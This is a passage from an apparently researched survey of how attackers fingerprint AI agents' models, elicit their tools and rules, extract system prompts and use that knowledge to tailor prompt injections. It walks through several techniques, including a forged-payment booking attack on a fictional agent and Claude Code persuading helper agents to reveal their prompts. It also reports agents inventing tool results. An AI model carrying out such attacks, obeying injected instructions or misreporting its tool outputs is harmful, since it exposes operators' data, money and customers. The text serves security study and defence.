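The result is better evidence about chatbots than about agents, because the test applications were simpler than most agents. None of the configurations gave the model tools, and four-fifths consisted of only a model and a system prompt, with no retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step.

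### Learning which questions to ask

Each question gives the operator another chance to notice the attacker, so attackers want to ask as few as possible. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to choose the questions. A language model wrote 50 candidate questions, and the program built a set from them one question at a time. Its reward at the end was higher for accurate identification and lower for longer sets, and it settled on three questions.

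Those three questions identified the model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.89 percent), compared with 148 (82.22 percent) for three questions chosen at random from the same pool. One model, SmolLM2, accounted for eight of the 21 extra successes.

The gain is modest, and the test was easy. Kurian and colleagues used nine small open models, which the original LLMmap had already identified in 178 of 180 attempts. They varied only the settings that control randomness and repetition, not the system prompts. LLMmap's first three questions had reached about 90 percent accuracy with 42 models and unfamiliar system prompts. The learned questions were not tested under those conditions, so it is unclear whether they would do better against a real application. The experiment does show that attackers can automate the choice of questions.

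### A quiz posing as a CAPTCHA

An attacker who runs a website can't easily question the agents that visit it, because an agent may treat anything unrelated to its task as an attack. Yan and colleagues got around this with CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. Many agents will try to solve a CAPTCHA to finish their work. In their method, CAPTA, the attacker's site replaces the usual puzzle with multiple-choice questions about preferences, most of which have several reasonable answers.

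Models can have consistent preferences. When Yan and colleagues asked models to choose a colour of the rainbow 20 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue. A test of ability would be less useful for telling models apart, since good models tend to give the same correct answers.

Yan and colleagues built and used the quiz in four steps:

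1. Two models wrote questions, leaving 275 after duplicates were gone. Seven models then listed possible answers to each one, and the researchers kept the 30 questions on which the lists overlapped least.
2. Another model removed options from each question to make the candidates' choices differ more. In one case, four models all preferred the same board-game piece. Without that option, each of the four favoured a different piece.
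3. The researchers put every question to every candidate model about 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. These frequencies make up the model's preference profile.
4. When an agent visits, the site compares its answers with the profiles and picks the model most likely to have given them.

The first three steps cost an estimated $485 in model fees. Once the questions exist, adding another model costs between $4.50 and $17.

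### From answers to a probability

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for the last step. The probability of a model given the answers is proportional to its prior probability times the product of its answer probabilities:

P(model | answers) ∝ P(model) × P(answer 1 | model) × P(answer 2 | model) × …

The prior probability is how likely it was that the agent ran on the model before the agent answered anything. Each answer probability comes from the model's preference profile. Multiplying the answer probabilities assumes that, for a given model, one answer doesn't affect the next.

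Suppose an attacker considers only two models, A and B, and believes that 90 percent of visiting agents use A. An agent answers three questions. The numbers here are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of choosing "harp" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of choosing "oak" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of choosing "Tuesday" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product of the three answer probabilities | 0.030 | 0.252 |
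| Product multiplied by the prior | 0.0270 | 0.0252 |
| Probability given the answers | 52% | 48% |

B is more than eight times as likely as A to give these answers, but A was nine times as common to begin with, so the two are now almost equally likely. If the agent gave the same three answers to the same questions again, B's probability would rise to 89 percent.

CAPTA leaves out the prior, which treats all candidates as equally common, so it would choose B after the first three answers. The prior usually makes little difference after ten or more informative answers. It matters more when two models have similar profiles and one of them is rare.

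CAPTA also adds one to every count in the profiles. Without this adjustment, an option that a model had never chosen would have a probability of zero, and one unusual answer would rule the model out. With 50 trials and ten options, the adjustment gives such an option a probability of one in 60.

### How CAPTA performed

With ten questions, CAPTA identified 25 models with a mean accuracy of 99.0 percent. Grok-4.5 was the hardest to identify, at 93.4 percent, because CAPTA sometimes misidentified it as Grok-4.6. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99 percent for every model. In this test, Yan and colleagues questioned the models directly, without an agent's harness.

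They then tested four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), each with seven models. The agents had to look up the weather through a service that presented the quiz. Across the 28 combinations, CAPTA identified the right model 94.1 percent of the time from ten answers and 99.7 percent of the time from 30 answers, which took three visits to the service.

The harness affected identification accuracy. With ten answers per trial, Claude-Sonnet-5 was identified correctly in 67.1 percent of trials in OpenClaw and 100 percent in Hermes. OpenClaw adds a notice saying that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this changed the model's choices. Using thirty answers raised accuracy in OpenClaw to 96.5 percent.

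The 99.7 percent comes from an easier test than the 99.0 percent in one respect, since CAPTA had to choose among seven models instead of 25. The researchers had also used those seven models to design the questions. They collected only 50 answers for each combination, or 1,400 in all, and drew repeated samples from them, which can't show how much the answers would vary from week to week. The profiles did carry over between tasks. In a separate test, profiles recorded during a neutral task identified the models with about 99 percent accuracy when the task was to check the weather or a flight.

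The attacker also has to get the agent to take the quiz. No agent refused in any of the 28 combinations, but the researchers had packaged the weather service as a "skill", an add-on that tells an agent how to use a service. The skill included a note that verification might be necessary. Agents that reached the service directly sometimes needed their user's approval first. An attacker would therefore do best to offer a service that people choose to install.

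### Watching a browser agent at work

A website can also try to identify a model without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) added code to web pages that recorded each click, scroll, key press and page change, with its time. They ran 14 models through two sets of research questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. From each session they calculated 41 measurements, such as pause length and how widely the clicks were spread, and trained a classifier on them.

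The classifier's best F1 score was 96 percent, for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it correctly identifies. The average across all 14 models was between 73 and 79 percent, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. The lowest score was 45 percent.

Identification also improves as more events are recorded. The average score was 27 percent after ten events, 56 percent after 50 and 72 percent after 100, so an agent that reads one page and leaves would be hard to identify.

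The classifier's performance depended heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models and a second harness. When they trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on the other, it scored between 10 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 74 and 81 percent. Performance also depended on the website, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 30 percent on Amazon.

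An attacker would therefore need to record each likely combination of model and harness on their own site. This is practical because the attacker can send agents there. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their main dataset in about three days and paid $2,890 for the commercial models.

These results suggest that the harness leaves strong identifying traces of its own. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite a study in which Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria told seven browsing agents apart by their behaviour and the technical details of their browsers. Self-hosted software is often even easier to identify. Censys, for example, recognised OpenClaw from the title of its control panel.

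### Reading encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of messages between an agent and its model, but not the size and timing of the packets. Most services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Models differ in how fast they generate text and how they divide it up, so their packets form different patterns.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier to recognise these patterns in 60,000 exchanges. The classifier distinguished ten models with 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged over the models, and 20 models with 92.2 percent accuracy. The most useful clues were the size, length and spacing of bursts (runs of packets travelling in the same direction).

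The test conditions favoured the observer. The researchers ran small open models on their own server and captured the traffic there, so it didn't cross a busy network. They assumed the observer could tell where each exchange began and ended. The pattern depends on the server as well as the model, so the same model might look different at another company. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), which identifies models from the time between pieces of text, reports 71 percent when the traffic passes through a VPN, a service that wraps it in another encrypted connection.

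Other research tries to recognise the agent instead of the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier work on traffic focused on text chat and overlooked agents. Its method, AgentPrint, achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced recorded traffic, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers.

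Traffic can also reveal what agents are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the kind of task from one agent's traffic with 66.5 or 78 percent accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. Every agent used the same small model, so differences between models could not have helped the classifier.

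Few attackers can use these methods, because they require access to the network between the agent and its model, for example through a compromised router or an internet provider. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that attackers need classifiers trained for each agent and provider, and get only a probable answer. Someone with network access may find it easier to watch the agent's computer look up the internet address of its model provider, since an unencrypted lookup reveals the provider's name. Pouryousef and colleagues deliberately left addresses out of their data, so their experiment doesn't show how much packet patterns would add to that information.

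### Models that are not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of models will name one of them even if the agent uses another. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version of LLMmap that turns a model's answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database. Adding a model means storing its signature, without retraining the classifier. Accuracy fell to 81 percent for models added this way. A further test for models that were not in the database was right about 82 percent of the time.

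CAPTA can reject an agent whose answers fit none of its profiles well enough. Yan and colleagues tested this with 30 questions, hiding the profiles of some of their 25 models. The results depend on how strict the test is:

| Known models wrongly rejected (target) | Unknown models detected: 20 known, 5 unknown | Unknown models detected: 5 known, 20 unknown | Known models identified: 20 known, 5 unknown |
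|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 89.8% |

Unknown models were easier to detect when CAPTA had only five profiles, because there were fewer models to confuse them with. A real attacker would want many profiles, so the figures for 20 known models are more realistic.

The browser study was much less successful with unknown models, most of which were only moderately distinguishable from known ones. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was on the list of known models. When it was not, attempts to distinguish it from the known models did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

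Companies also run modified versions of public models, and an attacker might want to identify the original. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on this task, which it was not designed for. LLMmap's first choice was correct in 5 of 22 cases, and its top three choices included the correct model in 11.

### Updates, routing and system prompts

When a provider updates a model, its preferences may change. Yan and colleagues would treat the new version as a new candidate and record its profile, which takes little effort. But the attacker first has to notice the update, and providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Two versions may also be hard to tell apart if the update is small. With ten questions, CAPTA misidentified Grok-4.5 as Grok-4.6 in 6 percent of trials, but with 21 questions the rate fell to 0.2 percent.

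Routing is a bigger problem for these methods. To save money, a harness may send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger one. CAPTA and LLMmap both assume that one model gave all the answers. A quiz about colours and animals might go to the cheap model, while the stronger one reads the page containing the attacker's instructions. The attacker would then confidently identify the wrong model. If the answers came from both models, the combined pattern might look most like a third model's. None of the experiments described here tested an agent that switches between models.

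Ordinary system prompts offer little protection against identification. LLMmap stayed accurate with system prompts its classifier had never seen. Text added by the harness can still interfere, as OpenClaw's warning did with CAPTA, but asking more questions largely offset the interference.

### Deliberate disguise

Several of the studies also tried to hide the model. The table shows how often the attacker identified it before and after, and whether changing the attack helped:

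| Disguise | Before | After | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewords every answer (Kurian and colleagues) | 90–100% | 5–45%, depending on the model | Not reported |
| The application replaces refusals and answers that name a model or its maker (Pasquini and colleagues) | About 95% | Less than half of that | Close to the original, using other kinds of question |
| The agent receives a fixed browsing procedure (Lugoloobi and colleagues; F1 scores) | 92% | 44% | 96% |
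| Extra instructions surround each prompt (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 93% | 70% | Not reported |

The disguises worked well against attackers who didn't expect them, but most of the protection disappeared where researchers let the attacker adapt. Similarly, adding random delays to a browser agent's actions made the original classifier less accurate, but a classifier trained on delayed sessions recovered most of the accuracy by relying more on the agent's actions than on their timing.

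Kurian and colleagues' rewording produced the largest drop, and the reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals. But they tested it against the standard LLMmap, not against a classifier trained on reworded answers. Rewording also requires running a second model for every answer, and users lose the exact wording, which can matter in code or legal text. It would not help against CAPTA, because the attacker sees only which options the agent selects.

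Pasquini and colleagues doubt that an operator can hide a model completely without making it less useful. Using 30 ordinary requests drawn at random from a public collection, such as requests to summarise or rewrite text, they still identified the model about 90 percent of the time. An operator could hardly block such requests, although 30 are easier to notice than eight.

Agents could also refuse CAPTA's quiz or give misleading answers. Yan and colleagues suggest that a site could prevent this by mixing in real CAPTCHA puzzles, which the agent must solve to continue. A harness that recognised preference questions and picked options at random would reveal nothing about its model, but nobody has tested whether a harness could recognise such questions reliably.

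### What knowing the model is worth

An attacker who knows which model an agent uses can refine an injection on that model without the target's operator seeing the failed attempts. The attacker can download the model if it is open, or buy access from the provider if it is commercial. The agent then receives only the questions used to identify the model and the finished attack.

Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on a chat application with web search, which they ran themselves. After LLMmap identified the model, they used a local copy of it to prepare an injection, which they planted on a simulated web page. The application retrieved the page and followed the injection. This single demonstration shows that the two stages can work together, but not how much the identification helped, because they didn't compare the result with an injection prepared without knowing the model.

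The evidence that tailored injections work better is indirect. Pasquini and colleagues say that tailored injections succeed significantly more often, and Lugoloobi and colleagues say that models differ systematically in how easily injections influence them. Both groups rely on earlier research rather than their own measurements. Yan and colleagues do not study the question.

There is also evidence that attacks transfer between models, which would make identifying the model less valuable. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Pasquini and colleagues and Lugoloobi and colleagues both cite, Zou and colleagues (2023) found text that got past the refusals of several models, including commercial ones they had not used to create it. But they studied jailbreaks, and an attack that makes a model answer a forbidden question may transfer differently from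 one that makes an agent misuse a tool.

An invented example shows why transfer matters so much. Suppose that five models are equally common, and that an injection tailored to one of them works 60 percent of the time on that model. The attacker either picks a model at random or identifies it first:

| How often the injection works on other models | Success with a random pick | Success with 95% accurate identification | Success with 80% accurate identification |
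|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 52% | 59.5% | 58% |

Identifying the model more than doubles the attacker's success rate if injections transfer poorly between models, even with a mediocre method, but adds less than eight percentage points if they transfer well. The rate of transfer matters much more than the difference between 80 and 95 percent identification accuracy, but the fingerprinting studies don't measure it. An attacker who can safely try several injections has even less reason to identify the model first.

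A website owner could benefit from knowing an agent's model even if the same injection worked on every model. The site could show malicious content only to agents running one particular model and a normal page to everyone else. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a security auditor using a different model would then find nothing wrong. They also suggest that a site could give an expensive model pages designed to make it reason longer, which would increase its user's bill. Defenders could use the same methods to identify an attacker's agent.

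Identifying the software may often be more useful to an attacker than identifying the model. An exploit for a flaw in a particular version of a harness or gateway tends to work every time, whereas a prompt injection works only some of the time. An attacker who recognises an old version of OpenClaw, for example, can look for a usable flaw among its hundreds of security advisories. Neither kind of identification reveals what a particular agent can reach. Zenity's researchers had to write to their test support agent to learn what it could reach.

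## Asking an agent what it can do

An attacker can often learn what an agent can access by asking it questions an ordinary customer might ask. But agents leave things out and make things up, so both attackers and testers have to check the answers.

### How conversation reveals tools and rules

An agent can repeat the tool descriptions in its prompt, but the surrounding system runs the tools and holds the credentials, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains. The agent can therefore tell a stranger that it has a refund tool and what details the tool needs, but it normally can't reveal the tool's password or the full permissions of the account the tool uses.

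The simplest way to find out what an agent can do is to ask it. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes Varda, a fictional AI travel agent designed to resemble real ones. When asked what has to happen before a refund, Varda often closely paraphrases its instructions. It also gives out an internal identifier for a flight offer, which the chat page doesn't display but which nobody has told Varda to keep secret.

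Refusals can also reveal rules. If an agent replies that it can't issue a refund until the customer cancels the booking, the attacker learns that cancellation comes first and that the agent probably has a refund tool. A plain "I can't help with that" reveals much less. An attacker can make borderline requests and compare the wording of the replies to work out rules that the agent would not state if asked.

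Error messages sometimes contain the names of tools and their parameters. For example, if a customer asks to book a flight without giving a date of birth, a carelessly built agent might show the customer the raw error, which names the booking tool and the missing field.

An agent's explanation of why an attack failed can help the attacker improve it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls et al., 2026) compared advice from two sources after failed attacks: the target agent itself, and a separate model that saw only what the test software passed on. Another model then used the advice to write the next attempt. Attacks succeeded on 57.3 percent of tasks with the separate model's advice and 63.2 percent with the target's own. A real attacker would probably gain less, because the researchers could question the agent in the session where the attack had failed,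 and an attacker who hides instructions in a document usually never sees that session.

Recovering an agent's complete instructions is harder than learning a few of its rules. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing extraction method on 150 system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The recovered text matched the original less closely when the prompts were longer and more structured. The match was also worse when the service showed only its final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool calls, as many agents do.

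### What public assistants told Akamai

In 2026 the internet security company Akamai tested how much public assistants would tell a stranger. Its researchers asked assistants simple questions on more than 170 hosts, drawn from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. All the assistants came from specialist chatbot vendors. The researchers sent each question on its own, without tricks or follow-ups.

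The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Question | Replies counted as successes | Successes that said yes | Yes, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can you do? | 85% | Not a yes-or-no question | – |
| What must you refuse? | 40% | Not a yes-or-no question | – |
| Can you search documents? | 54% | All | 54% |
| Can you take in content from systems such as support tickets? | 56% | 37% | About 21% |
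| Can you act through tools? | 45% | 24% | About 11% |
| Can you reach confidential data? | 73% | None | 0% |

Akamai generally counted a reply as a success if the assistant answered the question, even if the answer was no. The success rate for the tools question was 45 percent, but the assistant said it had tools in only about 11 percent of replies. Akamai may not have applied the rule consistently, because every success on the document question was a yes. Either no assistant said no, or Akamai counted those replies as failures.

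The 11 percent does not show how many assistants were hiding tools, because Akamai does not report how many had them. A chatbot that only answers questions from help pages would truthfully say no. Akamai also asked a smaller group to list their tools, and half of those replies contained tool lists or similar descriptions. Akamai does not explain how it chose this group. It may have picked assistants that seemed likely to have tools, or asking for a list may work better than asking whether tools exist.

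No assistant said that it could reach confidential data, but the researchers concluded from the tasks the assistants described that some of them must have had access. For example, an assistant that can look up an order needs access to order records. The denials may not have been deliberate, because a model may not receive any customer data until it calls a tool. An attacker can learn more by asking what an assistant does than by asking whether it can reach confidential data.

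Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a persistent attacker would learn more. It is reasonable to assume the assistants would disclose more, but some of what they disclosed may have been wrong. Akamai also sells a product that it says can detect such questions.

### Questioning an agent automatically

An agent's answers are easier to check on a test system, where the researcher knows the correct ones. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), a study by Michael Samson, introduced Agent Interrogator, an open-source program that maps an agent's tools through conversation alone. Its first questions cover broad capabilities, such as handling email, and later ones identify the individual tools behind each capability. A language model analyses the replies.

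Samson ran the program 20 times against each of three versions of a small banking agent. The basic version had two tools, and the program found both in 19 runs. It found neither in the remaining run, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. The second version had no tools, and the program reported none in any run.

The third version also had Gmail tools, supplied by an MCP server. The program found nine of this agent's tools in every run, but found those that came up later less often. It found one tool for removing labels in 75 percent of runs, another in 55 percent, and the tool for replying to emails in 45 percent. Samson had limited the program to five rounds of questions to keep costs down, and thinks that was too few for such a long list.

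Repeating the test makes it more likely to find a tool like this. If a single run finds a tool with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the email-reply tool, the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.55^3, or about 83 percent. In five runs it is about 95 percent. This assumes the runs are independent, which is fair if each starts in a new session, but the 45 percent success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 runs. A true rate from 26 to 66 percent would fit the result, which puts the chance of success in three runs between about 59 and 96 percent. If the program never has time to reach a tool, the tester has to allow more rounds, because repeating the run won't find it.

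The 20 clean runs on the agent without tools are encouraging but don't prove that the program never invents tools. A program that invented a tool in 14 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of producing 20 clean runs. In 3 of 20 runs, the program also recorded a garbled name for a banking tool as a separate entry. According to the *Agent Interrogator* project page, the current version merges repeated descriptions of the same tool.

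According to the SANS Institute, the program found the Gmail tools even though the agent's built-in prompts did not document them. The model could presumably describe the tools because the harness passes on the definitions it receives from the MCP server. Leaving tools out of the system prompt therefore doesn't hide them.

These results come from a version of the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, an easy target that its developers deliberately made insecure for training and research. The study doesn't show how the program would perform against an agent instructed to conceal its tools, and the project's list of future work still includes getting past such safeguards. The program also stops at any tool that is itself an agent, so it misses the tools that agent can use.

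### How far to trust an agent's account of itself

An agent's answers about itself are most reliable when the model can read the relevant information in its context. The context usually includes tool descriptions, but it contains no comparable text showing how the model will behave or how well it will do a task.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour and found that their answers mostly reflected what AI models do in general. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour less well than other models' answers about themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the study's scale). Models also gave more flattering answers when the question named them. An agent that says it would never follow instructions hidden in an email may therefore be describing how a good assistant ought to behave.

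Models also overestimate what they can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident when predicting its chances of success at various tasks. An agent that claims it can process a refund may have the tool but be unable to use it correctly.

Watching an agent do a task doesn't confirm that it has the tool either. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks after removing tools they needed. The agents frequently carried on, and some produced the correct answer anyway. The researchers checked 100 such cases by hand and found that in 91 the agent had answered without calling any required tool. The tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have memorised the answers during training. An agent is less likely to have memorised the details of a private order, but it could still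 invent a plausible delivery date.

Agents can also misreport what their tools return. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents sometimes state values that their tools never supplied, mainly when the input contained no sign that the tool had failed. When the input did include such a sign, the agents reported the failure.

### Checking the answers

A tester can start checking an agent's answer by asking again in a new session with different wording. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check in *Just Ask*, where they had a coding agent try to recover the system prompts of 41 models. They counted an attempt as successful if repeated questions and different methods of questioning produced sufficiently similar text, and all 41 attempts met that standard.

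In one case, the researchers could check the prompt they had recovered against the real one. The prompt belonged to a helper agent inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other researchers had extracted it from the published software. The two versions were worded differently but had a similarity score of 0.94.

Consistency alone is weaker evidence. About 27 percent of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and a model can be consistently wrong about its own name, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. Zheng and colleagues also queried the models through a programming interface, where a model may have no hidden system prompt. Without one, a consistent answer could be just a generic description of an AI assistant.

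The best way to check an agent's answers is to compare them with its configuration and the tool lists of its MCP servers. Logs of tool calls show whether the agent used a tool or only claimed to. The operator's testers can see these records, but an attacker usually can't.

Attackers can instead look for an effect outside the conversation, such as the email that Zenity's test support agent sent to the researchers. To test whether an agent can read a set of records, a tester can put a random code in one of them and ask the agent for it. The model can't have memorised the code and is very unlikely to guess it. The same kind of test can show whether the agent's account can open one customer's records or everyone's, information the agent may not have.

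### What each fact contributes to an attack

Amit's travel agent shows how such facts can add up. The imaginary attacker wants a confirmed flight without paying for it. Three kinds of information help:

| What the attacker learns | How it helps |
|---|---|
| A rule: the agent must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record | Shows which condition the agent has to believe is met |
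| A tool: the booking tool requires a flight offer and a payment reference | Shows what the agent has to supply, and that it can't simply skip the payment details |
| A data format: the fields in a genuine payment result | Helps make a false payment record look real |

The tailored attack leaves the agent's rules in place and tricks the agent into treating the customer as having paid. The agent then makes the booking as if it were following its rules. A generic injection that told the agent to ignore its rules would have to overcome them.

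The attack also depends on a fault outside the model. The booking server accepts the payment reference without checking that the payment exists. If it did check, an attacker who knew every rule, tool and format still could not get a ticket.

Varda is fictional, and Amit decided what the agent would disclose and what its servers would fail to check. The example therefore shows how reconnaissance could help an attacker, but not how often it does.

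### Whether tailored attacks work better

Several controlled experiments have compared attacks with and without knowledge of the target. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest difference. It tested attacks that used a malicious tool's description to try to make five simulated coding agents run a harmful command, whatever the user had asked for.

The attack succeeded 20 percent of the time on average when the program that wrote it had no information about the agent's internal prompt, which includes its instructions and tool definitions. The success rate rose to 71 percent with a related public version of the prompt and 70 percent with the exact prompt, so an old or incomplete leak was about as useful as the real prompt in this test. The benefit of the public version ranged from 18 percentage points for the agent modelled on Cline to 75 for the one modelled on Trae.

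The 51-point difference may exaggerate the value of knowing the internal prompt, because Xie and colleagues designed their method around having it. A handwritten attack from earlier research averaged 50 percent on the same simulated agents but only 2 percent on the real products. The method from Xie and colleagues averaged 50 percent on the real products when it was given the internal prompts and more training examples.

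Knowing only a few names helps much less. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) measured the effect of addressing an agent by its model's name and writing in its user's name. With both names correct, the attack's success rate rose from 12.69 to 16.79 percent. The correct model name alone raised it to 14.25 percent, and a wrong name of either kind lowered it to 11.1 percent. Identifying the model helped only a little here, but the attack only used the model's name and was not developed on a copy of the model.

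*LoopTrap* (2026) tested whether knowing an agent's behaviour in advance makes attacks more successful. The attacks tried to keep an agent working long after it should have finished, and counted as successful if they at least doubled its number of steps. A short set of tests first measured which kinds of pressure worked on each agent. Using these results raised the average success rate across eight models from 81.7 to 86.3 percent, although the rate fell for one model. Both versions of the attack had up to 20 rounds and were adjusted after failures, so the version without advance knowledge could gain much of the same information during the attack.

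| What the attacker gained | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the user and the model | 12.69% | 16.79% |
| A profile of the agent's weaknesses (*LoopTrap*) | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| The agent's own explanation of a failure, instead of an outside model's (Kang and colleagues) | 57.3% | 63.2% |
| A related version of the internal prompt (Xie and colleagues) | 20% | 71% |

The experiments used different agents and attacks, so their gains are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that detailed instructions and tool definitions are more useful to attackers than names.

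Tailoring attacks to a model can also make them much more likely to succeed. NIST, the US standards agency, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. When testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply.

None of these experiments tests the situation Akamai describes, in which an attacker questions a company's live agent and uses the answers to write a better injection. Li and colleagues propose a suitable measure called adversarial utility, which is the success rate of an attack that uses the extracted prompt minus the success rate without it. They report that their extraction method scored 30.5 percent better on this measure than existing methods when tested on agents that operate phones, websites and computers. That figure compares extraction methods, so it doesn't show how much an attacker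 gains from having the prompt.

### Using a manipulated agent to look around

An attacker who already controls an agent's actions can make it search its surroundings and report files, accounts and network connections that were not described in its prompt. This search is the reconnaissance stage of the promptware kill chain. It was rare in the cases that Brodt and colleagues coded, but tests suggest that many agents would do it if told to.

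*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 205 test cases to evaluate OpenClaw and five products based on it or connected to it. Reconnaissance, which here meant gathering information about targets such as internet domains, succeeded in 50 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the agent. Discovery, which meant exploring the agent's own machine and network, succeeded in 48 to 83 percent. Across all 13 categories, attacks succeeded in 16 to 55 percent of cases.

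Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how ordinary the requests look. System administrators list files, running programs and network connections every day, so an agent is likely to treat such a request as troubleshooting. OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 mini carried out 10 of the 14 reconnaissance tasks but none of the tasks that involved sending out stolen data.

The tests measured how the agents handled an instruction after receiving it, not whether an outsider could deliver one. The categories were also small, and the products used different models, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the six agents.

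A compromised agent can also question other agents that an outsider can't reach. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its system prompt and those of its helper agents. It disclosed its own at once, but the helpers refused. The researchers then told Claude Code to be more persuasive, and it talked the helpers into revealing theirs.

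## Which agents are worth attacking

To an attacker who has found and questioned several agents, the value of each depends largely on whose account it uses to call its tools, because that account limits what a manipulated agent can do. Researchers have shown how much damage particular agents could cause, but there is little evidence of how real attackers choose among agents. Where investigators recovered an attacker's records, the attacker had chosen among software products or kinds of business. None of those records shows an attacker comparing agents within one company, such as its finance, HR and support agents.

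### Whose account an agent uses

Most company systems require an account, and an agent can use one of three kinds.

An agent may act as the current user, so its tools can open only what that person could open anyway. Virtual Agent, a chatbot system from the business-software company ServiceNow, normally works this way. According to AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, the system can link an employee who writes from Slack to that employee's ServiceNow account and apply the account's permissions.

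An agent may instead use its builder's credentials. The builder signs in once to connect a tool, the platform stores the credentials, and everyone who uses the agent afterwards has the builder's access through that tool. Zenity calls this a classic misconfiguration of platforms that let people build software with little or no code.

Finally, an agent may have its own service account, which an administrator creates for software instead of a person. The administrator can limit the account's permissions to what the agent's job requires, but one in a hurry may grant access to a whole database.

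Outsiders can't see which account an agent uses, but its behaviour offers clues:

| Account | Outward signs | What a manipulated agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Current user's | The agent asks visitors to sign in before it uses a tool, and two people who ask the same question get different records | What that user can reach |
| Builder's | Visitors get internal data without signing in, and emails or new records carry an employee's name | What the builder can reach through the connected tools |
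| Service account | Visitors get internal data without signing in, and emails or new records carry a name such as "Support Assistant" | What the administrator granted |

These signs are inferences from how the accounts work, and each can mislead. If an agent fetches internal records for someone who never signed in, it can't be using that visitor's account, but it could be using either of the other two. The sender's name on an outgoing email suggests which account the agent is using, though a builder can make an agent send from a shared address.

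Different answers for different customers also don't show how much data an agent can reach. The agent may use each customer's own account, or it may use a service account that can open every record and look up only the right one. In the first case, the database restricts the agent to that customer's records, and a manipulated agent can't get past the restriction. In the second, the only restriction may be an instruction to the model, which prompt injection could override.

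An agent can require every visitor to log in and still run all its tools under the builder's account. Zenity asks separately whether visitors need to log in to the agent and whether its tools require their own login.

### Why a builder's credentials are valuable

Suppose an HR analyst builds an agent to answer questions about holiday rules. She connects it to the staff database with her own login and publishes it with no login required so that colleagues can try it. A stranger who finds the agent can use her access to the database without a company account.

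An agent that uses an analyst's database account can read the salaries and home addresses she needs for her work, even though the agent doesn't need them. The database records every search under her name, so a theft through the agent may look like her normal work. If she is promoted, the agent may gain access to more data even if nobody has changed the agent.

The agent's tools still limit what the stranger can get. If its only tool looks up how many days of holiday someone has left, the stranger gets only that, even if the analyst can open much more. A tool that can run any search of the database is far more useful to an attacker. Zenity therefore warns that even partial details of a tool show an attacker "where to invest time", and MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions* makes the same point about tool lists. Zenity lists stored builder credentials among the bad practices it sees, but doesn't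 say how many public agents have them.

### What else raises a target's value

An agent is worth more to an attacker if it can reach money or sensitive records, and if its actions are hard to undo. A company may never recover the money from a fraudulent bank transfer, and it can't take back a leaked medical file. By contrast, a draft reply that waits for an employee's approval does little harm.

The attacker also needs a way to get instructions to the agent, such as a chat window, an inbox or a form. To steal data, they need a way to get it out, such as an email tool. If the agent can make payments, an attacker who wants money doesn't need another tool to get it out, because the payment itself transfers the money.

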